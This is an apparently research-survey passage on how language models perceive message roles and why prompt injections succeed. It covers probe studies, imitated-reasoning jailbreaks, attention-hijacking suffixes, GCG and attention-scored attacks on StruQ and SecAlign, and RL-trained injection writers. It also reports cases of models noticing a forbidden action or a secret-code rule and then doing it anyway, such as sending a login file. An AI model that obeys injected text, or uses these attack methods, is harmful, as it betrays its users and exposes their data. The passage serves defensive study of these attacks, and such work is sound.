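The first test ran a short exchange about growing tomatoes through gpt-oss-20b. The team read the middle layer once with the correct tags, once with every tag removed, and once with the whole conversation inside a single pair of user tags. Each figure in the table is the average probability the probe gave to the text's original role.

| Text originally written as | Correct tags | No tags | Everything in user tags |
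|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| The user's messages | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| The assistant's replies | 96% | 92% | 92% |

Removing the tags barely changed the probe's readings, even though the probe had learned only to detect tags. In the third version, the reasoning was tagged as the user's words, yet its userness was only 2%. Style and tags apparently shift activations in the same direction, and style has the larger effect.

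One conversation on one model is thin evidence, so the team repeated the test with 200 real conversations on four open models. Each model rewrote the assistant's replies, so that they would be in its own voice. The wrong tags were now tool tags, like those around the ferry page. These are the readings for the text that users had written:

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
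|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tags lowered userness by 3 to 12 points, far too little to override the style. If tags alone determined the role, the middle column would be close to zero and the last one close to 100%. The tags had even less effect on assistant-style text, which still read as the assistant's at 85% to 98% inside tool tags. Later layers didn't correct the error.

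### System text and position

The model recognises system text by its position, whereas it recognises other roles by style. Ye and colleagues stripped the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, correctly tagged, 100 tokens in. That prompt scored only about 5% as system text, while the untagged conversation at the start of the sequence scored close to 100%. The score then fell almost steadily with distance from the start. It fell quickly even when the system prompt was in its usual place at the start.

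This matches the shortcut that Wang and colleagues found in the behaviour of a small fine-tuned model, and it suggests why long system prompts become less effective. The further a sentence is from the start, the less the network represents it as the developer's. However, this result comes from one model, gpt-oss-20b, which always receives the same opening prompt. That would teach it to expect system text only in the first few tokens.

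The reading also predicts behaviour to some extent. On 160 prompts in which system and user gave contradictory instructions, the team used the ratio of the two role readings to predict whether the user's instruction would win. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen prompt where the user's instruction won gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one where it didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ratio scored 0.74, against 0.59 for a prediction based only on the number of tokens.

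### From perceived role to attack success

Two experiments connect these readings to attacks. In the first, a user message made a harmful request and added a passage that imitated the model's own reasoning and concluded that the request was allowed. Models are designed to act on their own reasoning, so a passage that passes for it should escape the scrutiny that a user's argument gets. Across six OpenAI models, from gpt-oss-20b to GPT-5, these attacks succeeded 61% of the time. When another language model restated each passage in ordinary prose, keeping the argument but removing the imitated style, the success rate fell to 10%. The quality of the argument seems to have mattered very little, since absurd justifications succeeded about as often as plausible ones (60% and 63%).

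The team also made partial rewrites for gpt-oss-20b, each changing one aspect of the style. Ordered from the untouched passage to the full rewrite, the probability that the passage was the model's own reasoning fell from 79% to 75%, 65%, 60%, 42% and 20%. Attack success fell from 61% to 58%, 42%, 42%, 26% and 10%. A quirk of the rewriting could more easily explain a difference between two versions than a decline in both measures across six.

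The second experiment is closer to the ferry case. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page that contained a command to send a file of login details to an outside server. The team kept the command the same and wrote 212 framings for the text around it. Some framings claimed that the command came from the user, some claimed that it came from a tool, and some made no claim about its source. The team ran 1,000 trials and measured userness on the command's own tokens, before the model had written a reply. Attacks succeeded in 2% of trials in the group with the lowest userness and 70% of trials in the group with the highest.

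A framing that claims to speak for the user might simply be a better attack for some unrelated reason. To check, the team fitted a logistic regression that includes the claimed role:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.16 + 6.01\,U + 0.84\,D_{\text{user}} - 0.64\,D_{\text{tool}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the attack succeeds, and $U$ is userness on a scale from 0 to 1. Each $D$ is 1 if the framing claims its corresponding role and 0 otherwise. With the claimed role held fixed, a rise of 0.1 in userness multiplies the odds of success by $e^{0.601}$, or about 1.8, so userness helps predict whether an attack succeeds beyond what the claimed role predicts.

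All 1,000 trials used the same command and the same model, gpt-oss-20b, which was an unusually easy target. In an earlier test of the same kind, plain injected commands worked 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% of the time on the other models. The trials therefore leave open how steeply success would rise with userness on a model that resists most plain commands.

### What a linear probe can show

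The probes don't quite establish the paper's strongest claim, that the boundary between roles doesn't exist inside the model. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether a representation contains information from whether a linear classifier can read it, and warns that a probe may fail only because it is too simple. Low toolness likewise shows only that one probe didn't detect the tool tag, and the activations may still hold a record of it.

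Because the probes learned from neutral web text in different role tags, they could confuse style with source even if the model represents the two separately. Suppose a tag changes two features of a token's activation. One records only the source and is +1 in user tags and −1 in tool tags. The other tracks how the text sounds, and on neutral web text the tag moves it only slightly, to +0.5 or −0.5. Both features predict the role perfectly in training, so the probe uses both, say by adding them. Now suppose a real user's sentence appears in tool tags, and its wording raises the second feature to +3. The sum is −1 + 3 = 2, so the probe classifies the sentence as user text. But the source feature is still −1, and a later attention head could use it. Ye and colleagues concede something like this in a footnote, which says that style and tags share a feature only up to overlapping linear projections.

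The probabilities must also add up to one across the roles the probe was trained to distinguish. A userness of 88% therefore means that the text looks much more like user text than like text from the other roles. The probe has no separate category for a token from a user's request quoted in a web page.

A better test of whether a record of the source survives would train the probe on examples in which surface form and source disagree. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Readable Before Actionable*. They wrote 60 commands in six styles of paraphrase and presented each one either as a request to carry out or as part of a note to summarise, with or without quotation marks. In the strictest version, the test examples reversed the pairing of role and quotation marks used in training. The probe still distinguished instructions from data, with an AUROC of 0.924 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918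 on Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier given only features such as length, position and punctuation scored 0.508.

So even small models represent the difference between instructions and data in a way that survives a misleading format. But this isn't quite the distinction that role tags are supposed to draw, because both versions of each command appeared in a user message and only the surrounding request showed whether to obey it. The probe may partly have been detecting whether the user had asked for something to be done or to be summarised. No study with a comparable design has yet shown that a tool tag leaves a usable trace in the model's representation of text that sounds like the user.

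### Whether the confusion causes the failure

When Ye and colleagues changed the text, userness and attack success changed together. But the edits could also have affected attack success in other ways. For example, rewriting a passage in plain prose might lower its userness and, separately, make it look more like the jailbreaks the model learned to refuse. Showing that the model's representation of the speaker's role itself causes attacks to succeed requires changing that representation directly while keeping the text the same.

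*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) used steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations, or subtracting one, as the model runs. On gpt-oss-20b, steering along the axis between the probe's user and tool readings changed how often injections succeeded. On Qwen3-30B, steering of comparable strength along that axis had no effect, although steering along a different direction did. Userness also didn't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones on that model. A Qwen3-30B model was one of the four that mistook user-style text in tool tags for user text, so role confusion can be present in a model without driving its behaviour.

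Even on gpt-oss-20b, the model's confusion about who is speaking is a matter of degree, and an injection can succeed without looking mostly like the user. In 96% of Russinovich's samples, the injected text read as more tool-like than the legitimate record beside it, but successful injections still had higher userness than failed ones at all twelve layers examined. Russinovich also found a direction that separated attacks cleanly. Steering along it barely changed the success rate, which was 0.299 in one condition and 0.303 in the other, so a probe can evidently find a by-product of the decision as easily as a cause.

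Depth matters too. Yu and colleagues took pairs of prompts, one needing a weather tool and the other a calculator, and transplanted a single component of the activation from one to the other:

$$h' = h + d\,d^{\top}(h^{D} - h)$$

The unit vector $d$ points from the average activation for data to the average activation for instructions. The swap replaces the component of the recipient's activation $h$ along $d$ with that of the donor's activation $h^{D}$ and leaves the rest unchanged. At layers 8 to 16 of Qwen-2.5-7B, the swap never changed which tool the model chose, although a probe could already detect the role at those layers. At layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice in 82% to 98% of 100 pairs, while swapping everything except that component changed it in 4% to 7%.

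Yu and colleagues conclude that a role becomes readable before it becomes effective, but the late effect is suspiciously large. Both prompts in each pair were genuine user requests that differed in the tool they needed, not in their role, so swapping a pure measure of role between them should have done almost nothing. By the later layers, the "role" direction probably also carries information about which action comes next. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures sensitivity to the direction and doesn't isolate role.

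The probes have also covered a narrow range of models. Ye and colleagues probed models of 20 to 120 billion parameters and linked the probe readings to attack success only on gpt-oss-20b. Attack success also fell sharply on closed models such as GPT-5 when they removed the imitated style, but they could not probe these models without access to the activations.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) offers some independent support for the association on newer open models. It adapted the probes to measure how much injected text reads as system text. This measure distinguished successful attacks from harmless inputs with an AUROC of 0.822 on Qwen3.6-35B and 0.802 on Gemma-4-26B, and failed attacks from harmless inputs with an AUROC of 0.631 and 0.757 respectively. On Gemma, then, injections that the model ignored looked almost as privileged as those it obeyed. Gupta and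 Tembey warn that successful and failed attacks may also differ in wording, length and type, any of which could account for part of the gap.

### Perceiving the role and disobeying

Role confusion can't be the whole explanation if models can also get the role right and still obey the wrong party. The earliest evidence that they do is suggestive at best. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models of the GPT-4o generation two incompatible formatting rules, such as a minimum and a maximum number of sentences, one in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. The models followed a single rule 75% to 91% of the time, but when given both, they followed the system prompt's rule only 9.6% to 45.8% of the time, depending on the model.

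Llama-70B mentioned the contradiction before answering in 20.3% of its replies. Of those, 30.7% followed the system's rule and 37.7% followed the user's. GPT-4o mentioned it in 12.0% of its replies. Of those, 47.9% followed the system's rule, almost none followed the user's, and the rest satisfied neither. Detecting a contradiction therefore doesn't ensure that a model follows the system's rule. Nor does it show that the model identified the roles correctly, since a model can detect that two rules clash without registering which one came from the developer.

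Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, found the same ambiguity inside the network. Using an enlarged version of that dataset, Zeng measured how strongly each of the two rules pushed Llama-3.1-8B towards the first word of its reply. In 25.6% of the conflicts between system and user, the rules pushed in opposite directions, which Zeng reads as the network detecting the conflict. Yet the system's rule had at least as much influence as the user's in only 6.5% of cases. When both rules were in the user's message and one was presented as having majority support, that rule had at least as much influence as the other in 71.0% of cases. Llama seems to detect that instructions compete, and to give more weight to a claim of popularity than to a system tag. The measurement doesn't show whether Llama recognises that the system's rule comes from the system and discounts it, or never recognises this at all.

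Reasoning models are easier to study because they write down some of their reasoning. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) divide the model's task into three stages: identifying the relevant instructions, resolving any conflict by rank, and producing a reply that respects the result. They assign each failure to the first stage at which the written reasoning, or the reply after it, went wrong. If the reasoning reaches the right decision but the reply violates it, they call this a response realization failure.

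Models sometimes recognise a rule in their reasoning and still break it in their reply. In one case, the system prompt contained a secret code and forbade the model to repeat it, and the user asked for the system's instructions rewritten as pseudocode. The model noted in its reasoning that the code must not appear, but included it in the reply. This was the main type of failure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on security-related conflicts, while Qwen3.6-35B more often resolved the conflict wrongly. In long conversations about simpler formatting rules, Qwen increasingly failed to mention the system's rule.

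Another of their tests compares what a model does with what it can report. The system prompt required Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English, and the user later asked for a reply in French. As the number of unrelated exchanges in between rose from one to eight, the share of replies that stayed in English fell from 61.7% to zero. When the researchers asked Gemma whether the latest message conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, its answers were almost always correct at every conversation length. The information was still available, but Gemma didn't use it when writing the reply.

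Neither test shows conclusively whether the model recognises who is speaking. Written reasoning is not a complete record of the computation, and Kariyappa and Suh treat it only as evidence. In the French test, the tags, position and wording of the English rule all indicated the same source. The rule came first and sounded like a developer's, so Gemma could have identified its source without using the tags. The tests also involved conflicts between a developer and a user making an open request, not commands hidden in a web page.

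Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on hidden commands in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. They trained probes to detect whether an agent had just read an injection. The probes worked even on base models, before any training in how to behave, which suggests that pre-training alone teaches a network to register such text. Gupta and Tembey report that the team then examined 634 turns in which the probe had flagged a real injection to Qwen3-8B. In 47.0% of them, the model acknowledged the risk in writing but took no defensive action. In another 30.9%, it didn't mention the risk. A model that calls a command in a tool result risky has apparently not mistaken it for the user's command.

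A model can also perceive roles correctly at first and then misperceive them partway through an attack. In one transcript from Ye and colleagues, the user had explicitly warned the agent about malicious instructions in the page. The agent read the page and noted that uploading secrets was forbidden, but then adopted the imitation reasoning planted in the same page and sent the file. A count of final outcomes would record one successful injection whether the agent misread the role or failed to act on the earlier warning. Russinovich's steering test can separate these causes because it changes how the model reads the role without changing the text, but each model has to be tested separately. The results suggest that a sharper role signal would stop some attacks on gpt-oss-20b, but provide no evidence of this for Qwen3-30B.

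## What changes inside the model when an injected instruction wins

An attacker who can measure how close an injection comes to working can use software to search for one that works, without knowing whether the model misidentifies the speaker or identifies the speaker correctly and obeys anyway. Suppose the hotel's owner can run the ferry assistant's model on their own computer. The software adds some tokens to the hotel sentence, measures how likely the model is to recommend the hotel, and looks for other tokens that make the recommendation more likely. Optimising an input means searching for text that brings the model closer to a chosen result, as measured by a score. The result is usually a piece of output, but it can also be an internal state, such as a pattern of attention.

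The attacker is looking for

$$\max_{a}\; \log p_\theta(y_{\text{att}} \mid x \oplus a),$$

where $x \oplus a$ is the conversation with the extra tokens $a$ added to the injection, and $y_{\text{att}}$ is the output the attacker wants. Fine-tuning puts no ceiling on this maximum. It makes bad answers unlikely on average, and the search needs only one input where the training has had less effect.

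### Why the search is hard

A typical vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so there are $100{,}000^{25} = 10^{125}$ ways to fill 25 positions, or roughly $2^{415}$. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) puts the number at about $2^{450}$, which is a little high. Either way, there are too many for anyone to try them all.

Image classifiers are easier to attack than language models because software can make a pixel very slightly brighter, and the gradient, which is the slope of the score at the current input, predicts the effect of such a small change fairly well. A token can only be replaced with another token, which has a different embedding, and the slope at the old embedding may not predict the effect of the replacement. The standard search, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), still uses gradients to choose which replacements to try.

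GCG was among the optimised attacks behind the attack success rates of 1% and 8% against SecAlign. Chen and colleagues also plotted its progress on Llama3-8B-Instruct. Against the undefended model and the StruQ model, the search soon made the output the attacker wanted almost certain. Against SecAlign it stalled, and its final score was still worse than its starting score against StruQ. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign of robustness, but the plot doesn't show whether the search stalled because no input would succeed or because GCG failed to find one that would.

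### Drift in the activations

Research on detecting injections gives some idea of what a successful input has to change. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, compared a model's state before and after it read untrusted text. They recorded the last token's activation at layer $\ell$ when the model had read only the user's request, recorded it again when the model had also read the document, and subtracted:

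$$\Delta_\ell = h_\ell(\text{request + document}) - h_\ell(\text{request})$$

In the ferry case, $\Delta_\ell$ would capture what the page added to the request for a summary. The team trained linear probes on more than 800,000 examples, half of which had an instruction planted in the document. The test set included jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training) and malicious instructions, neither of which appeared in the training set. On each of six models, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, the probe at the best layer scored an AUROC of at least 0.99.

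The probe responds to more than a change of subject. In one test on the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3, two sets of documents contained the same questions, put to the model as requests in one set and worked into the prose in the other. The probe scored 0.577 at layer 7, close to guessing, and 0.997 at layer 23. In another model, Mixtral, drift started to grow at the beginning of the planted instruction and kept growing as the model read more of it.

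But drift doesn't show that the model obeyed. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the models' replies into those that carried out the planted instruction, those that rejected it and those that didn't react to it. Average drift was about the same in all three groups. Drift seems to indicate that an instruction has arrived. Dong and colleagues' probes similarly detected injections in agents that noticed them but took no defensive action. Abdelnabi and colleagues say it is still unclear what the activations capture.

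### Shifts in attention

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, looked at attention instead. The last token before the reply has the most direct influence on what the model writes, so for each head $h$ in layer $\ell$ they added up the weight this token puts on the tokens of the trusted instruction $I$:

$$\text{Attn}^{\ell,h}(I) = \sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i^{\ell,h}$$

In certain heads, the total attention on the original instruction fell sharply when the data contained an injection, and shifted to the injected instruction. Hung and colleagues call this the distraction effect. Types of attack that succeeded more often left less attention on the original instruction. Most of the signal came from a few heads. On Llama-3-8B, a detector using only 0.3% of the heads scored an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.821 for one using all of them.

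An attention head's weights sum to one, so when some tokens get more attention, others get less. An injection may therefore draw some attention away from the user's instruction without that loss determining which instruction the model follows. The tests also used short prompts. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, repeated them on AgentDojo, where the injection sits inside a long tool result. Averaged over five models, the detector's AUROC was 0.97 on short prompts and 0.57 on AgentDojo.

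Attacks on AgentDojo shifted attention in both directions. On Qwen2-1.5B, 41.7% of the heads gave the user's instruction a larger share of attention when an injection was present. A classifier that was trained on AgentDojo examples and could use shifts in either direction averaged 0.94. Kawasaki and Lee had only 51 AgentDojo samples, and about a quarter of the heads didn't keep a consistent direction when they resampled the data, so the figures for individual heads mean little. Still, the simple account in which attention moves away from the user's instruction seems to fit short prompts better than agents.

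*IterInject* (2026) tested whether attention affects the outcome by blocking attention to the injected text, one band of layers at a time, in 28 successful AgentDojo injections against Qwen3.5-27B. Blocking it in the middle-to-late layers reversed 32% of the successes (about nine cases), compared with 14% (about four) for the early layers and 11% (about three) for the last ones. Attention in the middle-to-late layers seems to matter, but two thirds of the attacks still succeeded without it, perhaps because other tokens had already picked up the injection's content in earlier layers.

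The clearest causal evidence comes from optimised text, though in jailbreaks rather than prompt injections. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) studied strings of tokens that GCG had found, mainly for the small model Gemma2-2B. These strings make the model comply with a harmful request when they are added to it. For 1,000 successful attacks, the team blocked attention from the string to the template tokens just before the reply, which include the role tag that opens the assistant's message. The attacks then almost always failed, whereas blocking the string's other routes stopped them only occasionally.

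The reverse experiment used 300 pairs of attacks, each pairing a failed attack with a successful one on the same request. Copying the attention output at those template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed. Ben-Tov and colleagues also measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the attention output at the last template token. Optimised strings contributed over 1.5 times as much as other added text, including handwritten jailbreaks, while the harmful request's contribution fell nearly to zero.

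GCG scored these strings only on the words the model produced, but the strings it found worked by dominating attention at the point where the reply begins. A jailbreak doesn't have to override a second party's instruction, so the result doesn't automatically apply to the ferry page. But it does suggest that a search could target attention directly.

### Where the outcome can still be reversed

In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) took runs in which a model obeyed an attack and replaced the whole activation at the last prompt token with the average from runs in which it resisted. On Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, a probe could detect an attack with at least 80% accuracy at every layer, but replacing the activation had little effect before layer 19. Replacing it at layer 24 made the model resist about nine times out of ten. Across five models with 4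 to 32 billion parameters, replacement at the best layer made the model resist in 77% to 92% of cases.

Those attacks were user messages meant to override a customer-service role set by the system prompt. On two public benchmarks with more varied wording, the peak fell to about 12%. For instructions hidden in retrieved documents, as in the ferry case, the replacement reversed 43.3% of cases, but a random vector of the same size did equally well. Wen and colleagues say this happened because the variety of topics in their documents diluted the average.

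Yu and colleagues made more progress on hidden instructions by comparing more closely matched examples. They paired agent runs with the same user task and form of tool output, where the injection succeeded in one run and failed in the other. Transferring the layer-20 activation from a successful attack into a run where the injection had failed raised attack success to 65.4%, compared with 5.6% to 7.5% for control edits. The reverse transfer lowered attack success to 15.2% in runs where the injection had succeeded.

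By that layer, the activation largely determines the outcome, and changing it still changes what the agent does. But the swap copies the whole activation, which may include an action the model has already chosen, so it can't show why the injected instruction won. A single correction also may not last. In longer runs, edits at a single position lost much of their effect in later layers, while repeated edits and edits across the whole injected passage still reduced attack success. The injected text stays in the context, so it can influence the agent again at each tool call.

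### Scoring attention instead of the output

Pandya and colleagues applied the idea of targeting attention to StruQ and SecAlign. They first tested how much gradients help the standard search, GCG, by comparing it on 50 examples with an otherwise identical version that chose its candidate replacements at random. The average difference in the final score was close to zero. One version could beat the other by a wide margin on a single run, but the margins shrank as the team averaged more runs, so they were mostly luck. The gradients had therefore given almost no guidance to the search that produced SecAlign's low scores.

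A later version of the search also scored how much attention reached the injected instruction. The table shows success rates on 40 examples against two SecAlign models, for different numbers of added tokens.

| SecAlign model | Added tokens | Standard search | Attention also scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 20 | 32.5% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 25 | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 35 | 70% | 82.5% |
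| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20 | 12.5% | 20% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 35 | 45% | 72.5% |

Scoring attention accounts for only part of the rise from Chen's original figures. On Mistral, rerunning the standard search with the same number of tokens raised the success rate from 1% to 32.5%, and scoring attention raised it to 75%. On Llama, the rerun gave 12.5%, compared with 8% originally, which is no real difference with 40 examples. Scoring attention then added just three successes. The large jump on Llama came with five more tokens, all in a new position, which raised the standard search to 32.5% and the attention-based one to 57.5%. With so few examples, that last figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 73%.

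StruQ did worse. With 20 added tokens, the standard search succeeded against it on 28 of the 40 examples for Mistral and 23 for Llama. The attention-based search then succeeded on 10 of the remaining 12 for Mistral and 8 of the remaining 17 for Llama, raising the attacks' total success rates to 95% and 77.5%.

Pandya and colleagues recommend that evaluations use random starting points instead of a fixed one, because the starting text strongly affects the result. They also recommend reporting how success grows as the attacker adds tokens, since success at one token budget is a poor predictor of success at the next. Testing has been slow to change. *LocalAlign* (2026), a newer training defence, still uses GCG as its main optimisation-based test, though it adds an adaptive black-box attack.

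A static test can also make a defence look better than it is. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of injections in tool output, SecAlign's test software reports an attack success rate of 0.5%. Shilov and colleagues reproduced the test and found that the software couldn't parse 90% to 95% of the SecAlign model's replies as valid actions. It counts those replies as failed attacks. In one setting, 100 cases produced 95 unparseable replies, four valid replies that resisted the attack and one successful attack, for a reported rate of 1%. The unparseable replies didn't do what the attacker wanted, but they are little evidence that the model had distinguished the instruction it should follow from the injected one.

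### A shallow defence or a weak test

The earlier test was weak, at least for Mistral, since the same kind of search with the same number of tokens did far better the second time. It is harder to say how shallow the defence is. The successful inputs existed before any search found them, and they worked without altering the model's weights or forging a role tag. SecAlign's training had therefore left many inputs on which the model still obeys the injection, though it had made them harder for one search to find.

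To train a model with SecAlign, Chen and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added weights, less than 0.5% of the total, all in the attention layers. These weights change how each token attends to earlier tokens and what information it passes to later ones, so whatever rule the model learned must act through attention. Pandya and colleagues also found that only a few attention heads in the SecAlign models had much influence on the probability of the attacker's chosen word. If the training mainly taught a few heads to give injected instructions less weight, text that draws their attention back to those instructions would undo the defence. The defence would then be shallow, in that a small internal change reverses it, even if it doesn't depend on an obvious cue such as position.

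This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it. Attention might simply be an easier score for a search to improve, wherever in the model the protection sits. Researchers could test between these explanations by blocking attention to the injected instruction in successful attacks on SecAlign, as Ben-Tov and colleagues did for jailbreaks, and checking whether the model follows the user's instruction again. Pandya and colleagues also didn't probe how the models identify roles, so we don't know whether their attacks work through role confusion.

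Their proposed standard for a strong defence can be applied without answering that question. It requires that the attack success rate rise only slightly even when the attacker can add many more tokens. SecAlign on Llama falls well short, since the rate rose from 20% to 72.5% with 15 extra tokens, and a web page has room for thousands.

The figures are a poor estimate of everyday risk because the attacker in these tests has the model's weights and knows the entire context. The hotel's owner would need to know the developer's system prompt and the user's exact request before writing the page. Pandya and colleagues say this assumption is often unrealistic. Their goal was also easy, since an attack succeeded if the reply began with a fixed word. They left harder goals, such as leaking private data from the conversation, to future work. But Chen and colleagues had tested SecAlign with the same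 access and the same goal, so neither the access nor the goal explains why the success rate on Mistral rose from 1% to 75%.

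## How far stronger training holds against attackers who adapt

The StruQ and SecAlign models that Pandya and colleagues broke had been trained only on injections that a script pasted into the data. Their failures may therefore be due to those early training methods and be weak evidence about training in general. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues point to a precedent from image recognition in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Image classifiers trained on fixed or weak attacks stayed vulnerable to new ones, while adversarial training, which searches for new attacks at every step, made them more robust, at least to the kind of attack it searched for.

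If language models behave the same way, adaptive attackers should beat the early defences easily and do much worse against models with stronger training. The first prediction has held up very well. The second is harder to judge because the attackers used in tests often resemble those used in training.

### Wider tests of the early defences

The original tests of StruQ and SecAlign mostly used one injected command, which told the model to print a fixed word. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested the two defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on more varied tasks. One test set had 4,900 pairs of a user's task and an injected task, drawn from seven language tasks such as spam detection and summarising. The other had 1,000 pairs of MMLU questions. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the model performs the injected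 task.

A hand-written attack that combined several known tricks scored between 0.03 and 0.14 against the defended models, compared with 0.52 and 0.46 against the undefended one. Jia and colleagues count this as partial success, but some of it may be chance, because a model that ignores the injection and gets the user's multiple-choice question wrong will sometimes pick the attacker's answer anyway. The SecAlign model answered only 34% of the MMLU questions correctly with no attack present.

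Optimised attacks give clearer evidence. Using the models' weights, the team ran GCG on 50 pairs from the first set and 25 from the second, once in its standard form and once adapted to imitate each defence's role tags.

| Defence | Seven tasks, standard GCG | Seven tasks, adapted GCG | MMLU, standard GCG | MMLU, adapted GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

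SecAlign did far better on the first set than on the second, so its resistance seems to depend heavily on what the injection asks for. Both defences also made the model considerably worse at ordinary tasks. Without any attack, its score on the seven tasks was 0.65 with no defence, 0.54 with StruQ and 0.48 with SecAlign.

Jia and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained on the instruction hierarchy. The hand-written attack scored 0.68 and 0.75 on the two sets, about what the model scored when asked to do such tasks directly. The training therefore appeared to fail completely, though the experiment may never have tested the hierarchy. The paper defines a prompt as instruction and data joined into one string. If GPT-4o mini received that string as a single user message, the instruction and the data had the same priority.

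Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, gave the attacker copies of the model saved at successive stages of the defence training, which normally only the developer has. An early copy is nearly as easy to attack as the undefended model, and an injection that works on one copy is a good starting point for attacking the next. With 50 examples per model, this method succeeded up to 96% of the time against SecAlign and up to 100% against StruQ. Ordinary GCG succeeded 6% of the time against SecAlign on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and allowing it as many steps barely helped, evidently because it started too far from the inputs that work.

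Outsiders don't have those saved copies, so the 96% shows how many weaknesses exist, not how easily outsiders would find them. But Yang and colleagues also tested weaker attackers, including one that had only the original and final defended weights. It built stand-ins for the missing copies and succeeded on 18 of 20 examples.

Another of their experiments partly answers the objection that the hotel's owner would have to know the system prompt and the user's exact request. The team optimised a single string on ten prompts and then tried it on 198 others. Against SecAlign on Llama, it worked on 75.3% of them, while a string from ordinary GCG worked on none. The team's string also worked 63.9% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a separately released model whose weights the team hadn't used in the search. Strings optimised on Mistral and Qwen models didn't work against Meta-SecAlign-8B at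 all. The goal was still only to make the reply begin with a fixed word.

### Attackers that learn from feedback

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and for each one chose the attack they thought most likely to work. The attackers ranged from software with full access to the weights to people who saw only outputs. They assumed the attackers had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether an attacker could break each defence at all. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although success rates had been near zero in most of the original evaluations.

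An attacking model trained through reinforcement learning succeeded in every case against StruQ. Against Meta-SecAlign, the team's search, in which a language model kept rewriting the most promising injections, raised the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 2% to 96%. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the search and gives its budget as up to 800 candidate injections for each of 80 pairs of a user's task and an injected task. The attack succeeds on a pair if any candidate works.

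The 2% and the 96% therefore measure different things. If every attempt had an independent 0.4% chance of working, an attacker with 800 attempts would succeed on 96% of the pairs, because $1 - 0.996^{800} \approx 0.96$. This is only an illustration, since a real search uses earlier failures to choose later attempts, but it shows how a model that resists nearly every individual attempt can still fail nearly every time against an attacker who can keep trying. More than 500 people took part in a competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, and they collectively succeeded every time on a subset of cases where the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

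RL-Hammer, a method from 2025, trains a language model to write injections, so much of the trial and error happens before the attack. The attacking model writes an injection, the target model responds, and the attacking model receives a reward if the target followed the injection. Reinforcement learning then makes rewarded kinds of injection more likely. Training requires no access to the target's weights, and the trained model can write injections for goals it has never seen. According to Shilov and colleagues, the original experiments reached success rates of up to 92% on models in the GPT-5 series, 77% on Claude Sonnet 4 and nearly 100% on a Llama-3.3-70B defended with SecAlign.

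Shilov and colleagues ran the method themselves on InjecAgent, using 100 attack goals held out of the attackers' training. In the last column, each attacker had trained on the model it attacked.

| Target model | Static attack | Attacker trained on this model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16% | 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B with SecAlign | 5% | 82% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0% | 95% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with SecAlign | 0% | 85% |
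| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 36% |

GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.6 Luna look equally secure on the static test, but their security differs widely against trained attackers. The 36% success rate against Luna depended on training against Luna itself, since attackers trained on the other GPT-OSS-based targets succeeded against it at most 6% of the time.

*Learning to Inject* (2026) describes a similar method that needs much less access to the target's environment and fewer queries. It succeeded 21.88% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model, while fixed templates never succeeded against that model.

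### Training on attacks that work

SecPO is the clearest test of whether better training would have let SecAlign withstand adaptive attackers, because it starts from the Meta-SecAlign recipe and changes two parts of it. One change is how it generates the training attacks. For each training example, a language model proposes injections, the model in training responds, and a second language model scores how far each response followed the injection. The search tries eight candidates in each of 30 rounds, and training uses the best of the 240. This is a rough version of the inner search that SecAlign left out as too slow. Chen and colleagues made the search practical by running it for many examples at once, so that training an 8-billion-parameter Llama took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors. For the larger Qwen3.6-27B, they reused the injections found against Llama.

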